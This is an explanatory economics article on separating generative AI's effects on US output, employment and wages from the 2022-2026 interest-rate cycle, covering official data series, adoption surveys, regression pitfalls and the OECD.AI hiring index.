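# Telling AI's effect on output, jobs and wages apart from the business cycle

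## The interest-rate cycle, the arrival of AI and the figures that record both

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, came into wide use in the United States after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Economists have since been trying to measure its effect on output, employment and pay. This is difficult because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun raising interest rates in March 2022 to bring down inflation. Higher interest rates reduce spending and hiring whether or not anyone uses AI, so a fall in hiring after 2022 has at least two possible causes, and a chart that begins in November 2022 is not enough to separate them.

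### Rates and releases, 2022 to 2026

The federal funds rate is the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Federal Open Market Committee, a group of senior Federal Reserve officials, sets a target range for it, and the cost of most other borrowing tends to follow.

The committee raised the range seven times in 2022, by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points at a time, according to the personal-finance site Finder. The range reached 5.25–5.50% in July 2023 and stayed there until September 2024, when the committee cut it by half a point. Further cuts brought it to 4.25–4.50% by the end of 2024 and, as the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* table shows, to 3.50–3.75% in December 2025. On 16 September 2026 the committee raised the range to 3.75–4.00%. In *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023*, CBS News linked the rise to inflation from energy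 prices. The committee held the range there on 28 October by ten votes to two. Both dissenters wanted a further rise, according to the *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), which Morningstar carried.

Businesses took up AI more slowly than the release of ChatGPT might suggest. OpenAI let other companies build on the model behind ChatGPT from 1 March 2023 and launched a version for large businesses on 28 August 2023. In the last quarter of that year, fewer than 6% of US businesses with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) sets out these dates in a dispute over whether AI has cut jobs for young workers. It also finds that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months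 before ChatGPT was released. An occupation's exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up its tasks.

Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI, but that does not change the order of events. The order is strong evidence that something other than generative AI started the fall. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when many more firms had the tools.

In the later years, interest rates rose, fell and rose again while the use of AI only grew, which helps separate their effects. If weak hiring improved after the rate cuts of 2024 and 2025, that would suggest interest rates were the cause, while hiring that kept weakening through the cuts would need another explanation. The comparison is imprecise because a rate change takes many months to affect employment.

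### Building AI and using it

AI affects the economy through the AI build-out and through its use at work. The build-out is spending on the data centres, chips, power supply and other equipment that AI runs on. Like any investment boom, it creates work as soon as orders are placed, in this case for builders, electricians and chip makers. Firms that use AI at work may produce more per hour, hire fewer or different people, and pay them more or less than before.

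By mid-2026 the build-out was far easier to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve staff, found sharp increases in data-centre investment and in the prices of inputs such as memory chips, large enough to raise headline inflation. They found only small effects on the labour market and productivity. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) described the usual order of such effects. The technology improves and gets cheaper, firms then invest and adopt it, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that. In July 2026 they judged that the data fitted a build-out phase better than the start of broad job displacement.

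The two routes can push the same figure in opposite directions. Total employment rises when contractors hire crews for a data centre and falls if a call centre uses software instead of staff to answer customers. Prices rise while chips are scarce, and may fall later if AI makes firms more efficient. Much of the equipment for the build-out is imported, and imports are subtracted in calculating gross domestic product (GDP). Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when imports of computer equipment jumped, those imports cancelled much of the investment's contribution to GDP growth. An estimated total effect near zero can therefore mean that AI did little, or that two sizeable effects offset each other. An analyst has to measure each effect separately to tell which.

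### What the official figures count

Four published series carry most of the argument about output, jobs and pay.

| Series | Publisher and timing | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | Federal Reserve, monthly | Real output of factories, mines, and electric and gas utilities | Construction, software and other services; goods made abroad |
| Payroll employment | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | Jobs on the payrolls of employers outside farming | The self-employed, farm workers, household staff |
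| Average hourly earnings | Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | Private-sector pay divided by paid hours | Benefits, irregular bonuses, share awards |
| Employment cost index | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly | Cost of pay and benefits for a fixed mix of jobs | The self-employed, federal employees, share options |

The industrial production index captures only a small part of AI activity. It counts the American-made chips and electrical gear that go into a new data centre and the power the site uses, but not the construction work or the imported servers. Its monthly movements also often have little to do with factories. In October 2026 the index fell 0.4% because utilities and mines produced less, while factory output rose 0.3% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains*, 2026). Anyone looking for AI's effect in this index should at least separate manufacturing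 from utilities, whose output depends heavily on the weather.

Payroll employment counts jobs, so a person with two employers counts twice. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, and the two measures can diverge. In November 2026 payrolls fell by 6,000, but unemployment also fell, to 4%, as the labour force shrank by 178,000. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker pointed out that average gains of 47,000 jobs a month over the previous three months were enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero. Fewer new workers are therefore a third possible cause of slow job growth in 2026, besides AI and interest rates.

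Average hourly earnings change when the mix of workers changes. If a firm has eight people on $40 an hour and two juniors on $20, the average is $36. If the juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises 11% to $40, although nobody has had a pay rise. If AI reduced junior hiring, the effect could therefore appear as wage growth in this series. The employment cost index avoids most of this problem by measuring the cost of the same mix of jobs each quarter, but it comes out less often. The two measures grew at similar rates in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September puts growth at 3.3% in the employment cost index over the year to June and 3.1% in average hourly earnings over the year to August. Prices rose 3.8% over the year to August, so on either measure pay bought less than a year before.

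All of these figures except the employment cost index, which is seldom revised, are provisional when they first appear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each payroll figure in the following two months as late replies come in, and once a year it realigns the whole series with tax records. The Federal Reserve also revises recent months of industrial production. These revisions can be large compared with any plausible effect of AI. When the bureau published the November figure, it cut its job counts for September and October by 78,000, as PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That is 39,000 a month, more than half the 71,000 that employers added in an average month of 2026. GDP is also revised. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) mentions a revision of growth in the first half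 of the year from 1.8% to 2.4%. A finding that rests on the latest two or three months may disappear when the figures are revised. A claim that some AI measure would have predicted the job figures needs to be tested on the figures as they stood at the time.

### The business cycle and the spreads that track it

The business cycle is the economy's swing between expansion and recession. In the United States, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. The two most recent recessions ran from December 2007 to June 2009 and from February to April 2020. The usual way to allow for the cycle is to mark recession months, but this misses the expensive credit and slower hiring that accompanied the interest-rate rises of 2022 and 2023, because those rises brought no recession.

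Analysts therefore turn to interest rates. The real federal funds rate, which is the rate minus inflation, is the better guide to how much borrowing costs in goods and services. Its value depends on the inflation measure used. The midpoint of the range after the September 2026 rise was 3.875%, so August's 3.8% inflation gives a real rate of about 0.1%. Federal Reserve staff expected a new statistical method to lower that inflation figure to 3.6%, which would give a real rate of about 0.3%.

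The term spread is the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds minus the yield on three-month Treasury bills. It is normally positive because investors usually want a higher yield for lending over a longer period. A negative spread, called an inverted yield curve, often occurs because investors expect the central bank to cut rates in a weaker economy. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* notes that inversions preceded each of the last eight recessions, but it also lists three false alarms, most recently the inversion from late 2022 to late 2024. In October 2026 the yields were 5.07% and 4.24%, a spread of 0.83 percentage points, and the Cleveland Fed's model put the chance of a recession within a year at 10.6%.

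That last false alarm could mislead research on AI. A model fitted to earlier decades would have predicted weak output in 2023 and 2024, but output held up. Researchers who use that model as a baseline will find higher output than it predicted just as AI was spreading, and may credit AI with the difference when the old relationship had merely failed.

Some commentators use the two-year yield in place of the three-month one, and the results can differ widely, so a study has to state which spread it uses. In late summer 2026 the ten-year/two-year spread was 0.39 percentage points, while the ten-year/three-month spread was 0.83. Connect CRE, a property-news service, said investors who expected a rate rise had pushed up the two-year yield, while the three-month yield stayed close to the current policy rate.

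A credit spread is the extra yield that companies pay over the government when they borrow. It usually widens when lenders fear defaults, so it serves as a warning of recession. In September 2026, spreads were wide on the debt that the largest cloud companies had issued for AI infrastructure, but the Federal Reserve minutes attributed this to the volume and long maturity of the bonds. Any spread index that includes such bonds now partly reflects the AI build-out.

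Hiring and pay tend to lag output. When orders weaken, a firm first cuts overtime and stops advertising posts. Its headcount then shrinks gradually as people leave and are not replaced, and any layoffs come later. Most employers review pay only once a year. Iscenko and Curto Millet interpret the drop in employment from November 2022 as the delayed result of a hiring freeze that spring. Comparing employment with interest rates in the same month would miss the connection and make AI look like the cause of the fall.

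### Confounders and mediators

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which makes them look linked. For example, there are more road accidents on days when many people carry umbrellas, because rain causes both. Analysts hold a confounder fixed to remove such a link. If they compare only rainy days with each other, the link between umbrellas and accidents should disappear.

A mediator is a step through which a cause works. Suppose a city paints a bus lane, journeys get shorter, and more people take the bus. An analyst who compares only days with equal journey times will conclude that the lane attracted nobody, because holding journey time fixed hides the effect.

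Interest rates can be a confounder or a mediator. In 2022 they were mainly a confounder, because they slowed hiring and changed what companies could afford to spend on new technology. By 2026 they were probably also partly a mediator. According to market commentary reported in the September minutes, heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure competed for capital and helped to raise Treasury yields and term premiums, the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds. If that is right, the build-out raises the ten-year yield, which makes borrowing more expensive for a furniture maker or a housebuilder, who then hires less. A study that holds the ten-year yield fixed leaves this part of AI's effect out of its estimate. The evidence for this effect on yields is only traders' opinion, with no estimate of size. But Federal Reserve staff also attributed some of the rise in consumer technology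 prices to the build-out, and the committee responds to inflation when it sets the funds rate.

### Reading a regression

Most of the studies in this field report regressions. A regression finds the line, or its equivalent with several causes, that lies closest to the data. A simple one might be

$$y_t = a + b\,x_t + c\,r_t + e_t$$

where $y_t$ is employment growth in month $t$, $x_t$ is an index of AI activity (any measured quantity of AI investment, invention, adoption or use), $r_t$ is the federal funds rate and $e_t$ is whatever the line fails to fit. The coefficient $b$ is the difference in employment growth that goes with one more unit of AI activity at the same interest rate.

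In an invented example covering the 24 months of 2022 and 2023, $b$ is −0.30 when the equation leaves out the interest rate, so each extra unit of AI activity is associated with employment growth 0.30 points lower. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample, is 0.10. A range of about two standard errors either side runs from −0.50 to −0.10, which excludes zero, and a newspaper would report that AI is reducing employment.

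Adding the interest rate shrinks the coefficient $b$ to −0.05 and raises its standard error to 0.12, because AI activity and interest rates rose together and the data contain few months in which one moved without the other. The range becomes −0.29 to +0.19. Because it includes both zero and a loss nearly as large as the original estimate, the result doesn't show whether AI had an effect.

Leaving out interest rates adds $c \times d$ to the AI coefficient, where $d$ is how much higher the interest rate was for each extra unit of AI activity. If $c$ is −0.50 and $d$ is 0.50, the product is −0.25, which changes the coefficient from −0.05 to −0.30. After September 2024, rates fell while AI activity kept growing, so $d$ turned negative. In those months, leaving out interest rates would make AI look better for jobs than it was.

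R-squared, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation fits. In the example, adding the interest rate raises it from 0.29 to 0.49. A high R-squared is not evidence of cause, since two series that both climb steadily for four years will produce one even if they are unrelated. Monthly data also make standard errors too small unless the analyst corrects for the similarity between consecutive months, because 24 similar months contain less information than 24 unrelated ones.

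## Choosing a measure of AI activity

Any such regression needs a series that represents AI activity, and the choice of series can change the result. In September 2026 about 24% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while an index of business payments gave about 56%. Researchers also use investment, the revenue of AI companies, patents, scores for how exposed each occupation is, and indices of AI hiring. Some use the text of company earnings calls or anonymised records of chatbot conversations. These measures start at different dates, cover different parts of the economy and have different sources of error.

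### Investment and revenue

The national accounts have no line for the AI build-out, so Soto and colleagues track it with several partial series. Quarterly filings give the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. That spending includes a good deal unrelated to AI, since servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. It also omits data centres that the companies lease. The Census Bureau's monthly figure for data-centre construction covers the buildings but not the computers inside them, which cost more than the buildings. A quarterly series in the national accounts covers computers and related equipment, including office laptops.

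To isolate AI's part of spending, some analysts extend the trend from before 2023 and attribute any spending above it to AI. This estimate gets less reliable each year, as other changes in spending mix with AI's. Others measure the increase since a fixed year. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs puts AI hardware investment in the United States at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. This method also counts growth that would have happened without AI. A category that normally grows 4% a year would be 17% above its 2022 level by 2026. Dollar figures also rise when chip prices rise, even if firms install no more chips.

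Venture capital is a worse guide to AI activity because a few deals dominate it. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, counted $62 billion of European AI venture capital in 2025. A single entry, British investors' funding of IT infrastructure, made up about 54% of it.

The revenue of AI developers such as OpenAI would measure use more directly, because customers pay for what they run. But no statistical agency publishes it. The figures come from companies and the press at irregular intervals, often as annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. They also include sales to consumers and to customers abroad. Revenue depends on price as well as use, so if the price of a task halves while the number of tasks doubles, revenue stays flat. Correcting for this requires a price index, which Soto and colleagues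 did not publish because most pricing is proprietary and large customers may not pay the posted rates.

### Surveys of businesses and workers

The main official measure of how many businesses use AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is 1.2 million businesses, and each receives the survey once every twelve weeks. The bureau sends it to 200,000 of them every two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. Since September 2023 it has asked whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025.

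The bureau has changed the question twice since then. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and after that about AI in "any of its business functions". The share saying yes jumped to between 17% and 18%. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. An analyst who joins the old and new series with one national multiplier will therefore show a rise in manufacturing adoption that comes only from the new wording. This matters especially for work on industrial production, which is mostly manufacturing. The series also has a gap just before the change, because the bureau collected no data during the government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025 (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*).

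On 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau replaced "AI" in its business survey with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with a presidential executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses reporting use barely changed. It was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Lichtenberg reported in early December that use had risen 0.4 points to 25.0%. That matches the difference between the first and third of these figures, so the comparison seems to span the change in wording.

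A rise of 0.4 points could also be due to chance. With 20,000 replies, an estimate of 25% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, and the difference between two estimates has one of nearly 0.9. Weighting the replies widens both. For most purposes, the best part of the series is from November 2025 to early October 2026, when the question stayed the same. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes use as staying between 17% and 20% until early May. Use then rose about twice as fast as before.

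The bureau draws a new sample of firms every year, so measured AI use can change even when the question stays the same. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart that seemed to show large firms giving up AI. In Willison's reconstruction, use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August. The bureau had switched to a new sample on 14 July, and only about 440 firms of that size reply to each survey, so the dip may have come from the change of respondents. By October 2026, about 40% of such firms answered yes to the wider question.

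Other surveys give much higher estimates than the Census figure of 18% at the end of 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey, a household survey that has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, found that 41% of the workforce used it at work in November 2025. An Atlanta Fed survey of business executives that month found that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI. Allen compared the three figures and attributed much of the gap to differences in what each survey counts as one unit.

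The headline Census figure for AI use counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by number of employees. Suppose 95 firms have 10 workers each and five firms have 1,000 each, and that 15 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI. Then 19% of firms use AI, but about 70% of workers are at a firm that does.

Weighting closes less of the gap than this example might suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted the bureau's survey answers by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure. Executives may know more about their firms or feel pressure to report that they use AI, and some businesses may think the Census question covers only substantial use.

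The 32% also looks too low compared with the household survey. Any firm whose workers use AI on the job is a firm where AI is in use, so the weighted share of firms should be at least as high as the share of workers, but it was nine points lower. The two surveys differ in coverage and dates, but the most likely explanation is that many businesses answered no, or did not know, while their staff were using chatbots. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of businesses told the bureau that they did not know. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses, the household survey for the share of workers, and the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI.

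Headline adoption rates count users without measuring how much they use AI. In the household survey, only 12% of the workforce used generative AI daily. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The adoption rate will flatten as it nears its ceiling, even if each user does ten times as much with AI as before.

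Payment records show which firms buy AI products without relying on what people remember or admit. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks the share of US businesses in its data that paid for an AI product in a given month. The share was 55.9% in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, but it covers only Ramp's customers, who may be quicker than most to buy software. Payment records also miss free chatbots and AI features in software a firm already had. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) opened a public dashboard that combines several adoption surveys, making it easier to check whether a change in one appears in the others.

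### Patents and exposure scores

Patents record invention, which comes before investment and use, and patent data go back much further than any adoption survey. The data arrive late because patent offices normally publish an application eighteen months after filing, and many patents never become products.

An exposure score describes occupations and does not change from month to month. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock built one of the most widely used in *GPTs are GPTs*, which first appeared in March 2023 and came out in *Science* in 2024. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. A paralegal's tasks, for example, include preparing legal documents. Human raters, and separately OpenAI's model GPT-4, then gave each task one of three labels:

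- E1: access to a chatbot alone would at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone would not do this, but extra software built around the model could, such as a tool that searches a company's files.
- E0: neither would.

An occupation's main score, which the paper calls beta, is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. A lower score counts E1 alone, and a higher one counts E2 in full. If an occupation has ten tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, its lower score is 0.3, its main score is 0.5 and its higher score is 0.7. The choice of score greatly affects how many jobs count as exposed. Eloundou and colleagues found that about 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, and just over 46% did once they allowed for extra software.

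The score measures how much time AI could save, so a high score does not mean that anyone in the occupation uses AI or that employers need fewer people. A lawyer who drafts faster may take on more clients. The ratings also reflect what people expected of models in early 2023. Because the score does not change over time, an analyst can use it in a regression over time only by multiplying it by something that does, such as the date or an adoption rate. The result also depends on which score the analyst picked. When Bertamini and colleagues tested whether employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly in European countries where AI hiring was strong, their estimates for six versions of the test ranged from −0.34 to −1.69. Two of the six were statistically significant at the 5% level by the conventional calculation, but only one by a second method based on simulation.

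Occupations exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, which respond to the business cycle differently from manual ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so differences between more and less exposed jobs can easily reflect something other than AI.

| Measure | What it counts | Frequency and start | Latest value | Typical failure |
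|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hardware investment | Spending above an earlier level or trend | Quarterly; the rise dates from 2023 | $697 billion above 2022 | Includes ordinary computers and price rises |
| AI-firm revenue | Sales of AI services worldwide | Irregular, from company statements | No official figure | Falling prices hide growing use |
| Census survey | Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | Every two weeks from September 2023 | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 | Changes in wording and sample |
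| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | Quarterly from August 2024 | 41% in November 2025 | Short history; people may misreport |
| Ramp payments | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | Monthly, from before ChatGPT | 55.9% in September 2026 | One company's customers |
| Patents | AI inventions | Continuous, over decades | No standard count | Eighteen-month delay |
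| Exposure score | Tasks that AI could speed up | Once, in 2023 | 1.8% to 46% of jobs mostly exposed | Measures potential, not use |
| OECD.AI hiring index | Growth of AI hiring relative to all hiring | Monthly from January 2018 | European median of 7.96 in 2025 | Provider withholds both counts |

### The hiring index and its missing counts

AI investment and adoption have both risen almost continuously since 2023, so their effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that rose in those years. The AI hiring index has fallen as well as risen, begins before ChatGPT, and covers many countries. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, publishes it using LinkedIn data. The index is the growth in hiring of people with AI skills minus the growth in all hiring. In the median European country, it was positive from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023 (−4.93 in 2022), and positive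 again in 2024 (6.80) and 2025 (7.96).

OECD.AI has a good reason to publish a relative figure. If LinkedIn gains members in Poland, its counts of AI hires and of all hires there both go up, and the difference in growth rates removes most of the distortion. But the same step discards the size of each change. Suppose that AI hires fall by 5% while all hires fall by 15%. The index is

$$100 \times (\log 0.95 - \log 0.85) \approx -5.1 + 16.3 = 11.1$$

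or about 11 log points, a unit close to a percentage change when changes are small. A headline would report a surge in AI hiring in a year when firms hired fewer AI specialists. The index would have the same value if AI hires had risen by 11.8% while all hires stayed level. A rise in interest rates that cuts general hiring harder than specialist hiring can therefore look like the spread of AI.

Bertamini and colleagues illustrate the problem with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons that included one of Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4%, which could be mistaken for a loss of popularity. Using the site's released records, they found that Claude's win rate against the same opponents had not changed, once they also held the mix of Claude models fixed. Fourteen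 new models had joined the site and took part in 57% of the later comparisons. OECD.AI does not release the equivalent counts for hiring, so outsiders cannot run the same check.

### What a regression on the index estimates

A researcher who wants to know whether AI hiring displaces other jobs might regress employment growth on the index. Bertamini and colleagues work out what the coefficient would contain. Write $h$ for AI hires, $H$ for all hires and $\Delta\log$ for growth in log points. The index is

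$$R = \Delta\log h - \Delta\log H$$

AI hiring partly follows hiring in general, so they split its growth into a piece that moves with total hiring and a remainder:

$$\Delta\log h = \gamma\,\Delta\log H + u$$

Here $\gamma$ is relative cyclicality. If it is 1, AI hiring rises and falls in proportion to all hiring, and if it is 0.5, a 10% fall in all hiring goes with a fall of about 5% in AI hiring. The remainder $u$ is the change specific to AI, and by construction it has no correlation with total hiring. Substituting this into the index gives

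$$R = (\gamma - 1)\,\Delta\log H + u$$

so unless $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the index contains total hiring as well as AI. Next, let employment growth be

$$g = \delta u + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the effect the researcher wants, negative if AI displaces jobs, and $\eta$ is everything else that moves employment, including the business cycle. A regression of $g$ on $R$ estimates $\mathrm{Cov}(R,g)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where the variance measures how much a quantity varies and the covariance how far two quantities move together. Replacing $R$ and $g$ by the expressions above gives

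$$\beta = \frac{(\gamma-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta\log H,\,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} + \frac{\delta\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,\eta)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Only the term with $\delta$ is the true effect. The term with $\gamma - 1$ comes from relative cyclicality, because total hiring moves both the index and employment. The term with $\mathrm{Cov}(u,\eta)$ comes from a common shock, which changes AI hiring and employment together without either causing the other. For example, a fall in technology companies' share prices could make them cut AI teams and office staff in the same quarter.

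Suppose that AI has no effect, so $\delta = 0$, and that there is no common shock. As an invented example, let $\gamma$ be 0.5, the variance of total hiring growth 100, its covariance with employment growth 10, and the variance of $u$ 25. The variance of the index is then $0.5^2 \times 100 + 25 = 50$, and the coefficient is $(0.5 - 1) \times 10 / 50 = -0.1$. The standard deviation of the index is about 7, and a rise of that size goes with employment growth about 0.7 points lower. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that AI destroys jobs.

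The data cannot rule out such a case because they give only one equation for the three unknowns $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the common shock. For any value of $\delta$, some common shock will make the equation fit. Data from more years or countries allow a more precise estimate of $\beta$ but do not help separate its components.

Researchers usually deal with unmeasured differences by adding fixed effects, which subtract each country's average and each year's average across countries. Subtracting country averages removes lasting differences, such as Estonia always hiring more AI specialists than Greece. Subtracting year averages removes shocks that hit every country alike. But if a recession hits Estonia harder than Germany, Estonia's total hiring falls further, which moves both its index and its employment relative to Germany's. Fixed effects don't remove this difference. The adjusted data follow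 the same three-part equation with a new, unknown common-shock term, so each adjustment adds one equation and one unknown.

A researcher could avoid this problem by assuming that $\gamma$ is 1 and that there is no common shock. Nobody can test the assumption about $\gamma$ with published data. Specialist hiring is lumpy and adjusts slowly, which suggests a value below 1, but it fell further than other hiring in 2022 and 2023, which suggests a value above 1. The assumption about shocks looks doubtful, because AI-specific hiring and European hiring in general cooled together in those years. A researcher could instead use an event that changed AI hiring without affecting employment or total hiring in any other way. Bertamini and colleagues looked at venture capital and the migration of skilled workers, but both rise in booms and may affect employment in other ways.

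### What publishing total hiring would change

If OECD.AI also published growth in total hiring, researchers could add it to the index to recover the growth of AI hiring, and then estimate $\gamma$ and $u$ directly. In a regression of employment growth on total hiring and $u$, the coefficient on $u$ would be $\delta + \mathrm{Cov}(u,\eta)/\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Relative cyclicality would no longer affect this coefficient, but the common shock still would.

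The next table keeps the invented example's variances and its covariance of 10 between total hiring and employment growth, but changes the other values.

| True effect | γ | Cov(u, η) | Coefficient from the index alone | Coefficient once total hiring is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | +0.2 |

When there is no common shock, publishing total hiring gives the right answer each time, including when AI displaces jobs and the index alone shows no effect. In the last row it makes the estimate worse, because it removes one of two errors that had cancelled each other. The researcher still learns that $\gamma$ is 0.5 and that any remaining error must come from a common shock.

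Growth rates alone would not be quite enough, because LinkedIn's membership growth would still affect total hiring even though it cancels out of the ratio. Bertamini and colleagues therefore ask providers for the levels of both counts and the membership base. The same reasoning applies to any regression on a published share whose parts are secret. It does not apply in the same way to the Census survey's adoption rate, because the number of American businesses is public.

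### The European test

Bertamini and colleagues regressed employment growth on the index, using Eurostat employment figures for 24 countries from 2019 to 2024. They included country and year fixed effects and controlled for migration of AI-skilled workers, higher education and national AI policy. When a country's index was one standard deviation higher, its employment growth was 0.47 percentage points lower. The 95% range for this difference was −0.97 to +0.02 points.

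Controlling for GDP growth and unemployment left the estimate at −0.46. This does not rule out the business cycle as the cause, because the cycle affects the index through total hiring, which neither control measures.

Very few countries produced the result. Without Türkiye the estimate shrinks to −0.35, and without Estonia it grows to −0.73. Bertamini and colleagues calculate that the 24 countries carry about as much information as 2.3 to 5.5 equally influential ones. That determines the smallest effect the study could reliably detect:

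$$\mathrm{MDE} = \left(t_{0.975,\,G^*-1} + t_{0.80,\,G^*-1}\right)\sigma$$

where $G^*$ is the effective number of countries, $\sigma$ is the standard error, here 0.24, and the $t$ values are the cut-offs for a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detection. The cut-offs grow without limit as $G^*$ approaches 1, however many years of data each country supplies. The smallest detectable effect comes to between 0.86 and 2.13 points, or 1.8 to 4.5 times the estimate. Even if all 24 countries counted equally it would be 0.70, which is more than any employment effect on record for earlier waves of automation. This design would therefore probably have missed an effect of realistic size, and a result of zero would have meant little. Bertamini and colleagues add that the multiple is not independent evidence against their estimate, because any estimate that misses statistical significance falls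 below its own detection limit.

They repeated the exercise on 26 countries from 2021 to 2025. The association was about half as strong, and it disappeared when they left out 2021, moving from −0.027 per index point to +0.002. Eurostat had redesigned its labour force survey that year, and employment growth in 2021 started from the pandemic slump of 2020. Leaving 2021 out of the earlier panel changed its estimate only to −0.45, so problems with that year do not explain the first result. They also tried a measure with a different denominator, the yearly change in AI specialists' share of LinkedIn members. This test had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47, and its estimate was +0.02, which is the best evidence in the study that the original association came from the index's construction. Two other versions of the measure gave negative estimates, but those tests were weaker.

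The index also changed between the two panels. Bertamini and colleagues downloaded it twice, and the correlation between the two files was only 0.45 for the countries and years they shared. The index was positive in 200 of 208 cases in the older file and in 119 in the newer one. They found no public notice explaining the revision. Anyone who uses the index should save the file and state the download date, since later readers may be unable to reproduce the result from the website.

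Bertamini and colleagues admit several limits. Their algebra assumes linear relationships and leaves out measurement error and changes in who joins LinkedIn. OECD.AI smooths the index, so publishing total hiring would help somewhat less than the algebra implies. Every measure of AI hiring they tried comes from LinkedIn, so any quirks in its data could affect them all. Total employment can also stay level while some workers lose jobs and others find them, or while hours and pay change. Their $\delta$ also holds total hiring fixed, which excludes the part of AI's effect that total hiring mediates. If a bank uses AI for work it used to give to graduates and stops recruiting them, total hiring falls, and $\delta$ leaves out that loss even when every count is public.

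## Finding AI in official figures for output, jobs and pay

Official statistics include the counts that the AI hiring index leaves out, but they have no category for AI. Analysts therefore have to decide which existing categories include AI spending and estimate how much of the change in each comes from AI. For output, the estimate depends mostly on imports, because foreign factories make most of the equipment in an American data centre. For jobs and pay, totals and averages can hide changes among small groups of workers.

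### Where a dollar of data-centre spending goes

A campus that trains AI models and draws 200 megawatts of power costs about $8.2 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) in *Financing the AI Buildout*. About two-thirds of that pays for computing equipment and the rest for real estate and power infrastructure. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts the imported share at close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only about 10% for construction. Applying 90% to the equipment and 10% to everything else implies that roughly 60 cents of each dollar goes to imports.

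| Part of the dollar | Cents | In industrial production? | In GDP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported servers, chips and network gear | 60 | No | Cancels out |
| American-made equipment | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Buildings and power infrastructure, domestic part | 30 | Only materials and machinery from American factories | Yes, except land |
| Buildings and power infrastructure, imported part | 3 | No | Cancels out |

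GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When a company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP stays the same. Statisticians subtract the import only because the investment figure already includes it.

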